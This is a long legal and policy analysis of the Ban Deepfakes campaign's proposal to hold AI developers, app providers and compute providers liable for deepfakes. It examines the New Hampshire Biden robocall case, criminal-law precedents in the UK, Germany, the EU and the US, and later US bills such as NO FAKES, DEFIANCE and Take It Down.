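# Supply-chain liability for deepfakes: the Ban Deepfakes campaign's legal proposal

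## The 2024 proposal: liability from the model's developer to the user

A deepfake is an AI-generated picture, recording or video in which a person appears to do or say something they never did. The term also has a wider technical sense, which an expert witness described to the Senate Commerce Committee as any text, image, audio or video that an AI-powered system synthesises automatically. Campaigners mostly mean the harmful cases, such as fake nudes of classmates or faked recordings of politicians. In early 2024 a coalition called Ban Deepfakes argued that punishing the people who make or share deepfakes would never be enough, and that the law should also reach the companies whose models, apps and computers make them possible. Its members included ControlAI, an advocacy group, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, both concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

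Three texts set out the proposal. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) is a short policy statement dated 31 January. Two of the group's staff, Miotti and Wasil (2024), published the long version, *Combatting deepfakes*, in February. An open letter with the same title as the statement, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), followed on 21 February. The letter is not strictly the coalition's own work, since its lead author was Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, and the press release, PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* (2024), lists ControlAI and FLI among the groups that promoted it.

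### How a deepfake comes into being

Training a generative model takes a great deal of computing power and skill, but using the finished model takes very little of either. The user supplies a photo or voice sample of the target and types a description or script. According to the open letter, a single photo can be enough for a convincing video, and Miotti and Wasil point to apps that do this in under 30 seconds. Checks on the user can be minimal. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning software lacks proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that when the non-profit Consumer Reports cloned an employee's voice with six commercial tools, four of them required little more than a ticked box confirming the right to do so.

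How users access the model matters a lot for the legal argument. Some companies keep the model on their own servers, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs call the model. OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E this way. Such a company can require accounts, cap and log requests, refuse some of them, cut off a user, or patch the model for everyone at once. Other companies let users download the tool. Miotti and Wasil give the example of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program that runs on the user's own computer. Its makers can't see what people do with it or take it back.

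The paper describes a supply chain that starts with the developer, who trains the model. An app provider (the paper's term is "model provider") offers the model to users, sometimes after altering it to make better deepfakes. Compute providers rent computing power to both the developer and the users. The person who makes the deepfake is at the end of the chain. One company can fill several roles, as OpenAI did with DALL-E.

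### What the three texts ask for

Under civil liability, an injured person sues, usually for money, and in most cases has to show only that their version is more likely than not. Under criminal liability, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can lead to prison. In civil law, negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so a company that took sensible precautions is not liable even if harm followed. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the harm its product caused however careful it was.

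| | ControlAI | Miotti and Wasil | *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who make or spread deepfakes | A crime; victims may sue | A crime; victims may sue | A crime to "knowingly" create harmful deepfakes or "knowingly" help spread them; sexual deepfakes of children a crime even if the child is fictional |
| Developers | Must show reasonable techniques against deepfakes, that these are hard to circumvent, and that training data hold nothing illegal | The same duties, under the name of negligence | Must prevent harmful deepfakes; liable if safeguards are "too easily circumvented" |
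| App providers | Must show reasonable efforts to prevent deepfakes, including detecting and disrupting attempts | Must monitor users, detect attempts and shut out offenders; access through a revocable API, with verified accounts | "Distributors" of software have the same duty as developers |
| Compute providers | No duty | Same duties as app providers | No duty |

The paper models the compute providers' duty on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to verify their clients' identities, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones. As a precedent for developers, it cites the requirement that makers of GPS chips ensure the chips stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can build them into weapons.

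The letter is looser, and it is milder on individuals. It limits criminal penalties to people who act knowingly, and it doesn't mention a victim's right to sue the person who made the fake. It may be harsher on companies, because "too easily circumvented" is a test of how the product performs. A developer could do everything its peers do and still fail that test.

### Why go after the suppliers

Miotti and Wasil argue that an authority can supervise the handful of companies able to train a powerful model, but has no hope of policing the billions of people who can use one. They name OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Midjourney as developers, along with DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap, which fit the argument less well. Few firms may be able to train a leading image model from scratch, but many more people can adapt someone else's, as Miotti and Wasil implicitly acknowledge by mentioning "tweaked" models.

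Creators are also hard to hold liable. In October 2023, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. According to the reports Miotti and Wasil cite, the victims did not know which boys were responsible or whether the pictures still existed. Miotti and Wasil also cite over 100 fake videos of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that promoted an investment scam on Facebook. The group behind the videos had been caught doing the same thing months earlier, but Miotti and Wasil knew of no legal action against it. ControlAI's statement adds that creators are "often underage", which is a fair reason to doubt that punishment will deter them. That doubt is in tension with the statement's first demand, which is to make creating deepfakes a crime, and none of the three texts proposes a separate rule for minors.

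Downloads supply the reason for acting early. Since nobody can recall a tool once it is on people's computers, the law has to bite before release. Miotti and Wasil follow this a long way: they want access to run through an API that the provider can withdraw, and they predict that under their rule malicious users could reach deepfake technology only through APIs. Read literally, that rules out publishing any capable open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. (Whether the models already in circulation defeat the argument is a separate dispute.)

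The last step in the argument is that companies currently act only when they choose to. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a huge image collection used to train many image models, and the organisation responsible withdrew it, though no law cited in the paper obliged it to. The paper also says that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost computing power from Amazon Web Services after similar material came to light, but the article it cites is about a different company, OctoML, ending its partnership with Civitai. This mismatch doesn't undermine the point that companies act voluntarily. It also doesn't affect the comparison all three texts draw with CSAM and malware, where they say the law already holds a whole chain responsible, though that comparison needs checking against the actual offences.

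All three texts also argue that the problem is urgent, but their figures deserve less weight than they got. The claim that deepfake sexual content rose by more than 400 percent between 2022 and 2023 comes from Home Security Heroes' *2023 State of Deepfakes* (2023), which analysed 95,820 videos, 85 channels and over 100 websites, and counted only what researchers found on the sites they searched. The letter's press release applies the 400 percent to all deepfake creation from 2019 to 2023. The 3,000 percent rise in "deepfake fraud" comes from Onfido, a firm that sells identity checks. As Which?'s *Scam alert* explains, Onfido was counting attempts at identity fraud, so the figure is weak evidence about cloned voices on the telephone or fake investment videos. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, credits the same percentage to a different verification firm. It also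 reports that deepfakes had grown from 0.2 to 2.6 percent of US identity fraud, which suggests how small the base was. The letter's third figure, 550 percent growth in deepfakes since 2019, is arithmetically correct, since the number of known videos rose from 14,678 to 95,820. Deepfakes were clearly increasing, but the case for supplier liability rests on who can control what, and halving the growth rate would barely affect it.

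### Who has to prove what

Miotti and Wasil say that companies should be "liable for negligence", and in the next sentence that they "must show" they have applied preventive techniques. These rules place the burden of proof on different parties. In an ordinary negligence suit, the victim has to prove that the company was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Under "must show", the victim points to the deepfake and the company has to prove that it was careful.

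There is a decent argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer. The company holds the evidence that would settle a case, such as its safety tests, the filters it tried and its logs of users' requests, and a victim can't get it without expensive litigation. The argument against is that some of what the company must prove is open-ended. It is unclear how many failed attacks would show that a safeguard "cannot be easily circumvented". A large developer can pay for months of testing and file the report, but a small one may decide not to release its model, or may release it without knowing whether it meets the standard.

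The paper is inconsistent about training data. Its summary would require developers to "guarantee" the absence of illegal material, which is close to strict liability, but the body of the text would make them liable "unless they use reasonable techniques". On a later page, by contrast, ControlAI calls for everyone involved in creating a deepfake to be held accountable for "the damages they cause", with no mention of care in that sentence. Miotti and Wasil had draft bills for the US and the UK, which they offered to readers on request. A statute would have to choose between these standards, and the choice matters because a company can insure fairly cheaply against breaching a duty of care but can hardly insure at all against every misuse of its product.

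### The trouble with the definition

ControlAI's statement and the paper both define deepfakes as voices, images or videos generated by AI without consent "that a reasonable person would mistake as real". The statement adds that satire, memes and parody fall outside this definition.

Watermarking hides a statistical signal in AI output so that software can recognise it later. Miotti and Wasil reject it as a solution for two reasons. First, a Harvard team showed that an attacker can remove watermarks. Miotti and Wasil state that robust watermarking is impossible, but the researchers they quote write only that such schemes will "likely" fail against a determined adversary, and some people who make deepfakes may not be that determined. Second, labelling a deepfake does not prevent its harm. Many sites that host sexual deepfakes openly present them as AI-generated, and the women in them still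 suffer humiliation and distress.

That second ground is convincing, and it undermines the definition. If the site announces that the video is fake, a reasonable viewer does not mistake it for real, so the video is not a deepfake as the definition is worded. A pornographer could therefore escape the ban by adding a caption. One repair is to judge the picture without its caption. But a realistic, clearly labelled parody would then also be a deepfake, and the proposal would rely far more on its exemption for satire, which is half a sentence long and too brief for that role.

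ControlAI seems to have noticed the gap for labelled fakes. The later page's frequently asked questions include whether people could bypass the ban by labelling their fakes, and its definition no longer mentions deception. It now defines deepfakes as AI-generated media made without consent "to produce sexual imagery, commit fraud, or spread misinformation". The ControlAI statement for British parliamentarians has a similar test of purpose, limited to "real people". This test covers labelled pornography, but it requires developers to prevent something that depends on the intent of people they don't know. "Misinformation" is also much vaguer than "mistake as real".

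The letter's published text covers "non-consensual or grossly misleading" media, but The Hill, reporting on it when it had some 400 signatures, quoted "non-consensual and grossly misleading". With "and", the letter could hardly cover the fictional children in its first demand, since an invented child cannot give or refuse consent. With "or", it can cover them, but it also covers misleading material whose subject agreed to it. The letter also expresses some hope for the reverse of watermarking, in which cameras cryptographically sign genuine photographs so that viewers can check what is real. That would help against fraud and election fakes but would do nothing for the girls in New Jersey.

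### The Biden robocall

Miotti and Wasil applied their scheme to one case that events have since tested. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script in which President Biden told New Hampshire Democrats to "save" their vote for November. On 20 January 2024 Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, turned it into audio on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Carpenter said in the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him* that this took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar; he was paid $150. The next evening, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the US communications regulator, Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of its sister company, Life Corp. Lingo Telecom put about 2,000 of them onto the public telephone network, according to the FCC's case against that carrier. The caller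 ID showed a number tied to a prominent local Democrat who knew nothing about it.

The paper predicted that under existing law the creator might face election-fraud charges and nobody else in the supply chain would face any legal consequences. Under its proposed rule, the creator would be "unambiguously" liable, and a negligent supplier would be sued.

Kramer's liability proved ambiguous. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts, half of them felony voter suppression and half impersonating a candidate, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. He had argued that the primary, which the national party had refused to sanction, was a meaningless straw poll not covered by the voter-suppression law. Five months later a federal judge found for the League of Women Voters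 and three voters who had sued him, awarded the voters $7,500 each and barred him from making similar calls nationwide. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explained that the acquittal did not prevent this judgment because the civil claims rested on other statutes with a lower burden of proof. Kramer had also never appeared in the civil case, so the court took the allegations as true. AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reported that he told reporters he would not pay the damages and that he has also refused to pay the FCC fine.

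Hardly any of this depended on the voice being a deepfake. The FCC's fine was for the false caller ID, which is an offence whatever the content of the call. The civil judgment rested on laws against voter intimidation, calls using an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent, and political messages that hide their origin. A recording by a good human impressionist would have broken the same rules. If making or spreading a deepfake had been an offence, Kramer at least could not have relied on the straw-poll argument, though only the jurors know whether that argument won the case. Even the telephone rules may be loosened. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to relax them for political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

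The paper was half right about the rest of the chain. Companies did face consequences, but for carrying the fake, and the paper's diagram does not include carriers. Lingo, which called itself a victim of the scheme in a filing summarised by Law360's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire et al v. Kramer*, paid $1 million to settle with the FCC and also settled with the League. Voice Broadcasting and Life accepted a consent judgment after the court refused to dismiss the claims against them, a ruling described by Free Speech For People (2025), whose lawyers acted for the voters. Rathenau Instituut's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, written while the EU's AI law was still a proposal, seems to fit this case better because it divides the life of a deepfake into five dimensions and warns against regulating the technology alone.

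The prediction held for ElevenLabs, which was not named in the League's suit and faced no penalty or requirement under the FCC's order. Within days the company had suspended the account behind the audio, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). Hosting a model allows this kind of control, but the company used it only after the calls had gone out. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* judged that ElevenLabs was still one of four firms failing to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Under the paper's rule, ElevenLabs would have had to justify letting a customer clone the sitting president's voice. It is hard to say whether it would have lost. All three voters in the civil case realised that the caller was not Biden,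 and all three voted, so a defence lawyer could have disputed both deception and harm.

Carpenter's case is harder. He made the recording, so under Miotti and Wasil's rule he is the creator and a criminal. Under the letter's rule, he is a criminal only if he acted "knowingly", and he said he had thought Kramer worked for Biden. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," he told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2024). ElevenLabs, one step further back in the supply chain, could have made a similar defence.

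## How existing criminal law treats those who supply the means

Carpenter's defence was that he had made the weapon and someone else had fired it. Whether that defence succeeds depends on the mental element of the crime, meaning what a person must have intended, known or disregarded to be guilty. The most blameworthy state of mind is wanting the crime to happen, followed by knowing or believing that it will happen, and then by recklessness, which is seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. Negligence is the least blameworthy, because a negligent person may never have noticed the risk.

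The campaign's comparison with malware and child pornography holds for people who knowingly handle the prohibited material, and for people who build or sell tools for criminals. But Miotti and Wasil's rule would also cover makers of general-purpose tools who were merely careless, which none of the main offences does.

### What the statutes require

The UK offences are in section 1 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978*, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (under *Computer misuse offences*) and sections 6 and 7 of the *Fraud Act 2006*. The main US counterpart on child pornography is section 2252A of the federal criminal code (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*).

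| Law | Conduct | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of Children Act | Making an indecent photograph of a child, or a computer-made image that looks like one | Deliberate act, knowing that the image is or is likely to be indecent |
| Protection of Children Act | Distributing or showing such an image, or possessing it in order to do so | Defendants can escape by proving that they had not seen the image and neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was indecent |
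| US section 2252A | Distributing, receiving, reproducing, advertising or possessing child pornography | "Knowingly" |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, adapting or supplying a tool for computer crime | Intending its use in an offence; for suppliers, believing such use likely is enough |
| Fraud Act, section 6 | Possessing an article for use in fraud | Intending that someone will use it for fraud |
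| Fraud Act, section 7 | Making, adapting or supplying such an article | Knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intending that use |

According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the police, "making" an indecent image includes downloading one, though a 2002 ruling protects people who come across an image by accident. The Service's guidance lists separate offences of possessing a photograph, possessing certain drawn or computer-generated images, and possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning any item containing advice on sexually abusing children. The manual offence at least concerns help with a crime, but it would be hard to describe an image generator as a manual.

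The defence for distributors is the best precedent the campaign has in this field. "Cause to suspect" depends on what a sensible person would have noticed, so a distributor can be guilty through carelessness. The defendant also has to prove innocence, much as Miotti and Wasil say a developer "must show" that it took care. But this rule applies to people who distribute the indecent photograph itself, and selling a camera doesn't count as distribution.

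One paragraph of the US statute covers altered pictures of an identifiable child and carries a sentence of up to 15 years in prison. It could apply to the New Jersey case if the fakes were explicit enough to count as child pornography and the boys meant to share them. Victims can also sue anyone who breaks the statute, so the campaign's pairing of prosecution with private lawsuits is not new. The letter's demand about fictional children fits the statute less well, because the statute allows a defence for much material made without any real child. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, also notes constitutional limits on prosecuting computer-generated images.

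These laws may also criminalize testing that the proposal would require. To find out whether a model will produce CSAM, a developer has to try to make it do so. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Stanford researchers want Congress to protect companies that run such tests. A developer that must show its safeguards are hard to circumvent would need the same protection.

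### Tools for hacking, fraud and counterfeiting

Section 3A is closer to what the campaign needs because it covers tools, including programs and data. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A supplier is guilty if they believe a tool is likely to be used in a crime, even if they don't want that to happen. If Parliament copied that rule for deepfakes, it would cover an app provider that kept supplying its app after seeing from its logs that customers mostly uploaded pictures of classmates to undress them digitally.

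It is much less clear how the rule would apply to a general model with ten million users. The developer can be nearly certain that someone will misuse it. Section 3A doesn't specify whether "likely to be used" refers to the program as a whole, which could make most makers of popular tools liable, or to the copy a particular customer receives, which would make hardly any of them liable. Either way, the test is what the supplier actually believed, so a developer that never looked into misuse is safer than one that studied it and wrote down the results. A negligence rule would remove that advantage, which seems to me a stronger argument for the campaign's standard than the comparison with malware.

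The Fraud Act is harsher on those it covers, with up to ten years in prison for making or supplying articles for use in fraud. Its definition of an article includes data, so a fake video of Rishi Sunak made to sell a bogus investment is itself an illegal article. Miotti and Wasil write that under their proposal "creating deepfakes for financial fraud would be outlawed", but it was already illegal in England, where the harder task is catching the people who do it.

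Section 7 of the *Fraud Act 2006* applies narrowly to toolmakers. The official note on the section gives the example of a device that makes electricity meters malfunction, which has few honest uses, whereas a voice-cloning app has many. Under section 6, as Solicitors Journal points out, the fraudster can be someone other than the person who possesses the article, but there must still be a fraudulent purpose. If a company commits an offence under the Act, directors who consented or connived are also guilty, but those who only failed to pay attention are not.

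Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, draws a different comparison on FLI's campaign page: "Counterfeiting people should be outlawed, just like counterfeiting money or legal documents." He is talking about the counterfeiters, but the EU's directive on currency counterfeiting also covers their suppliers. Its article on *Incitement, aiding and abetting, and attempt* makes helpers punishable, and a separate offence applies to people who intentionally make or hold tools specially adapted for counterfeiting. That offence covers an engraved plate for a euro note but not an ordinary colour printer. Pinker's comparison therefore supports a ban on nudifiers, apps that turn pictures of real people into fake nudes, because they are much like the plate. It gives little support to a case against general image generators, which are more like the printer.

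### When a toolmaker becomes an accomplice

A toolmaker who escapes these specific offences may still be guilty of helping with someone else's crime. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this question under German law. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors helped lead the legal analysis. The user who generates the material is the main offender. The people responsible for the model can be guilty of assisting if they had at least conditional intent, which roughly means they saw the crime as possible and accepted it. The quality of the content moderation and the presence of a feature for sharing results may affect the outcome. German law punishes negligence only where a statute expressly provides for it. German courts also cannot convict a company, so the defendant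 would be a person, such as a chief executive or the researcher who published the model.

US law is more demanding. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, concludes that knowing about customers' crimes and doing nothing is generally not enough, because an accomplice must intend the crime to succeed. It contrasts the Backpage and FedEx prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty and three more were convicted at trial. FedEx, according to its indictment, kept delivering for online pharmacies after officials repeatedly warned it that they were breaking the law, but it gave them the same service as everyone else. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. The developer of a general image model seems much closer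 to FedEx than to Backpage.

Prosecutors have occasionally charged manufacturers that intended no harm. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives knew of the flaw and put savings first. The jury acquitted Ford. Even that charge depended on Ford knowing about the danger, which negligence does not require.

### Bank checks and GPS chips

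Negligence has better precedents outside the law on accomplices, and Miotti and Wasil cite two. A bank that skips its customer checks breaks the rules even if nobody can prove it wanted to help a money launderer, and the breach doesn't make it one. Likewise, the maker of a GPS chip must build in the speed limit whether or not any buyer is planning a missile. The paper also discusses the UK's Online Safety Act, which similarly requires social media companies to find and reduce illegal content, with fines of up to 10 percent of global revenue.

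Customer checks suit businesses that have a continuing relationship with the user, such as compute providers and app providers that host their own models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, recommended them for AI in testimony to Congress in 2023. The checks are useless once someone has downloaded the model. The GPS rule looks more promising for developers because the restriction is built into the product. But that rule sets a numerical speed limit, which a chip can apply by measuring its own speed. An image model has no way to tell whether the woman in a photograph consented, and its developer has no equivalent number to design to.

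### The intent problem in the Criminal Justice Bill

Miotti and Wasil proposed a negligence standard partly because they thought a law that depends on intent could be evaded. On their reading, the UK's Criminal Justice Bill, introduced in November 2023, would have punished those who create equipment with the intention of enabling intimate images. They worried that a company could publish models and guides specifically for intimate deepfakes, then say it only meant to help people alter pictures with consent, even if the vast majority of its users were altering them without consent. The bill lapsed with the 2024 general election, and the UK later created offences aimed at AI tools.

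A company that publishes a guide to faking nudes of other people cannot easily escape criminal liability by denying intent. A court does not have to believe the denial, and the Backpage case shows how prosecutors can prove intent from what a business does. The guide would be good evidence. The denial is far more effective for a company that offers a general image generator, because in that case it is true. Prosecutors cannot prove intent that does not exist, so a legislature that wants to reach such a company has to drop the intent requirement.

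### Aiding and abetting under EU law

On 22 February 2024, the day after the open letter appeared, FLI tried to reach developers through an EU directive on violence against women that negotiators had just agreed. The directive would require member states to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes, and also aiding and abetting that offence. In *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe*, Tsalidis (2024) argued that a company whose system generates the deepfakes directly enables the crime, so the rule on aiding and abetting might cover it. As evidence, she pointed to sites that openly advertise what their models can do and to training data full of explicit material.

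Her article numbers come from the provisional text. The European Parliament and Council's final version, the *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024), or Directive (EU) 2024/1385, puts the publishing offence in Article 5 rather than 7, aiding and abetting in Article 9(2) rather than 11, and jurisdiction in Article 12 rather than 14. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law, so courts have had little chance to test her argument.

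Tsalidis admits that some member states do not recognise companies as capable of crime, and Germany is one of them. She also notes that the publishing offence applies only where serious harm is likely, and that corporate liability for developers depends on the "broadest reading" of the rule. The adopted directive has no article on company liability in its chapter on offences. Article 5 covers only intentional conduct, and making a deepfake counts only if the maker then releases it to the public. If a boy fakes a nude of a classmate and keeps it to himself, he commits no offence under the directive, so the developer cannot be liable under it for aiding one. Member states may go further, but the directive doesn't oblige them to.

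The mental element is the biggest obstacle, and Tsalidis doesn't address it. The directive doesn't define aiding and abetting, so national law determines what the helper must have known or intended. Her argument that developers play more than an "insignificant or auxiliary role" shows that they contribute to the crime, but an accomplice must also have the required knowledge or intent. A site that advertises fake nudes may well show it through its advertising, but the developer of the general model the site uses may never have heard of the site.

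### What is familiar and what is new

Punishing people who make or knowingly share deepfakes would extend existing offences, though the campaign would take them well beyond sexual images and fraud. Punishing those who build or sell nudifiers for abuse would also be a modest step, and a legislature could borrow most of the wording from section 3A or section 7. Customer checks by app and compute providers would be new to the AI industry, but banks have had to make similar checks for years.

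The new element is making the developer of a general-purpose model liable for what strangers do with it because its safeguards were inadequate. Criminal law has no good precedent for that. Closer precedents are found in safety regulation and the civil law of negligence, where a company can owe compensation without being anyone's accomplice. Miotti and Wasil's demand for suppliers belongs in the same category, so the comparison with malware makes it seem more established and more punitive than it is.

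## US bills since 2024 and the free-speech objection

Civil law was the campaign's best chance of reaching developers in the US, because several bills before Congress in 2024 would already let victims sue. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brief *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (13 May 2024) covers eight bills and offers new wording for seven. Four of the eight deal mainly with labelling AI output. The other four would let people sue over fakes of themselves, and FLI tried to make sure that all four would also let them sue the company behind the AI system.

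### FLI's amendments

The NO FAKES Act of 2023 would give people a property right in their digital replicas, meaning highly realistic computer-made versions of their voice or likeness. FLI thought the wording might already cover developers but wanted a clause that clearly did. Its amendment would make anyone who makes an AI system available to the public liable if the system can produce unauthorised replicas "without extraordinary effort". This liability would apply regardless of what developers knew or how much care they took, whereas people who publish a replica would be liable only if they knew it was unauthorised.

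The test is close to strict liability, except that a developer whose safeguards hold is not liable. Suppose a developer builds the best filters in the industry, but after release a teenager finds a rewording that gets past them in ten minutes. The system can now make unauthorised replicas without extraordinary effort, so the developer is liable to anyone injured as a result.

FLI proposed an ordinary negligence test for the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, a House bill from Representatives Morelle and Kean. A victim could sue the developer or provider of the system behind the image, but only if the company "intentionally or negligently failed to implement reasonable measures" against such use. The developer with the excellent filters would probably win that case, but one that released a clumsy model with no safeguards would probably lose, even if the fake took a skilled user several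 days. The NO FAKES test might not hold that second developer liable. The victim would also have to prove the failure, whereas Miotti and Wasil's "must show" puts the burden of proof on the company.

The NO AI FRAUD Act of 2024 already covered some toolmakers. It would make anyone who distributes a "personalized cloning service" liable, but only if the service's primary purpose or function was to imitate particular people. FLI objected that general-purpose generators would escape liability, and proposed replacing the primary-purpose test with the same "without extraordinary effort" standard. The bill would also require actual knowledge that the person had not consented. FLI wanted to change this to "knows or should have known", because an actual-knowledge rule gives companies a reason not to check for consent.

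In FLI's text, the "should have known" standard applies to people who publish a replica and to those who contribute to someone else's violation. Distributing the cloning service is a separate ground of liability with no knowledge requirement. The change would therefore matter most to companies such as hosts and compute providers, while a developer that released its own model would face the stricter rule for distribution.

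FLI also changed the unit for damages from each violation to each injured party. The bill set a minimum of $50,000 per violation for distributing a cloning service, and FLI feared that releasing a service would count as one violation however many people it harmed. If a single service had produced fakes of 30 pupils in the New Jersey school case of October 2023, the company might owe $50,000 in total under the bill, but it would owe $1.5 million under FLI's version. Victims could claim their actual losses instead if those were higher, plus the company's profits from the fakes. The minimum still doesn't depend on how many fakes exist of one person. Paris Hilton says there are more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). If one service had made them all, her minimum would be $50,000.

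FLI proposed its strictest wording, perhaps by accident, for the DEFIANCE Act, a Senate bill on sexual deepfakes. Under the amended sentence, if the person who disclosed the image knew or recklessly disregarded that the victim did not consent, the victim may sue that person, the developer or provider of the system used, or any combination of them. The sentence sets no standard of care for the developer, not even the "extraordinary effort" test. FLI did not explain why it treated the same developer so differently under two bills about the same kind of image.

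The changes to the labelling bills have the same purpose. FLI wanted AI output to carry the model's name, version and developer so that victims could find out whom to sue. But FLI's objection to disclaimers, that malicious users can easily remove them, applies to this information too.

### Statements and polls in October 2024

*US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (Cumming, 2024), which FLI published on 1 October 2024, quotes two members of the House. The House itself had not voted on such a call. LaTurner, a Kansas Republican, said that developers "should be held liable for the harms they cause", and Morelle, a New York Democrat, said much the same. In the quoted remarks, neither member says whether a careful developer should be liable.

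The polls that Cumming cites have the same gap. In one, 84 percent of respondents said that companies whose models generate fake political content should be liable, and 4 percent said they should not. In another, 70 percent supported legislation to that effect and 13 percent opposed it, with majorities among Republicans, Democrats and independents. In a third result, 75 percent favoured developer liability for scams and deceptive political tactics. When asked about ElevenLabs and the New Hampshire robocall, 66 percent were in favour and 14 percent against. Cumming names neither the pollsters nor the sample sizes. The large margins suggest that the idea is popular, but the polls don't show whether the public wants strict liability or negligence. They also all concern politics or scams, whereas most of the bills that moved in Congress were about sexual images or performers' likenesses.

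Max Tegmark, FLI's president, restated the campaign's "must show" demand in the same article.

### What Congress did

Congress has passed only one major deepfake law since then, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Blocked* explained, while it was still a bill, that it makes publishing non-consensual sexual images a crime, including AI-generated ones, and requires social media companies to remove them on request. The final Act gives platforms 48 hours. If the New Jersey case happened again, boys who posted the pictures could face federal charges and the platform would have to remove them. The Act puts no duty on the company whose app made the pictures.

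The DEFIANCE Act would add a right for victims to sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake, requested and received one, or held one intending to share it, if that person knew or recklessly ignored the lack of consent. Damages are $150,000, or $250,000 where the image is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and labelling the image as fake is no defence. The bill has no equivalent of FLI's clause on developers. A victim might argue that a nudifier company "made" the image and was reckless about consent, but this argument would hardly work against the developer of a general model. The bill passed the Senate on 13 January 2026 and was still waiting for a House vote in late November, according to Semblen's tracker of members' positions, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, an appeal from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, warns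 that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before its December break.

The NO FAKES Act is the only one of the three with an explicit rule for toolmakers. Its sponsors introduced a revised text on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit offering a product or service "primarily designed" to create unauthorised deepfakes. This is essentially the test FLI had tried to remove from the NO AI FRAUD Act. The test covers nudifiers and celebrity voice-cloning sites but not general image and voice generators.

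The list of supporters fits this reading. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, names among the endorsers OpenAI, one of the developers that Miotti and Wasil wanted to make liable, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which belongs to the Ban Deepfakes coalition. The union has good reason to take a narrower bill that might pass, but it now backs the kind of test that the campaign's co-founder rejected. The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (2025) had already objected that the 2025 revisions would largely insulate companies like Google and "protect AI software designers".

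The bill would also override future state laws on digital replicas, so states might lose the power to make a broader rule for developers.

The question is hypothetical for now, because neither chamber had passed the bill as of early December 2026. Four senators, including Cruz, raised concerns in committee, mostly about free speech. Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

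### The free-speech objection

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil-liberties group, argued against the 2025 version in *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, which opens with a teacher who shows fourth-graders an AI-generated Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The bill exempts historical works, but not if they give the false impression that the person really took part. FIRE therefore thinks that a realistic Reagan could cost the teacher thousands of dollars. The example is a little strained, since the teacher can tell the class that the video is fake, and the bill concerns public use. But a documentary maker who fills a gap in archive footage would have real reason to worry. So would a news editor, because the exemption for news applies only when the replica is the subject of the story or materially relevant to it. The right can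 last up to 70 years after death, so heirs could sue as well.

FIRE argues more broadly that a law can suppress speech even if no one loses a lawsuit under it. A cautious editor who has to ask a lawyer whether a clip qualifies may drop it.

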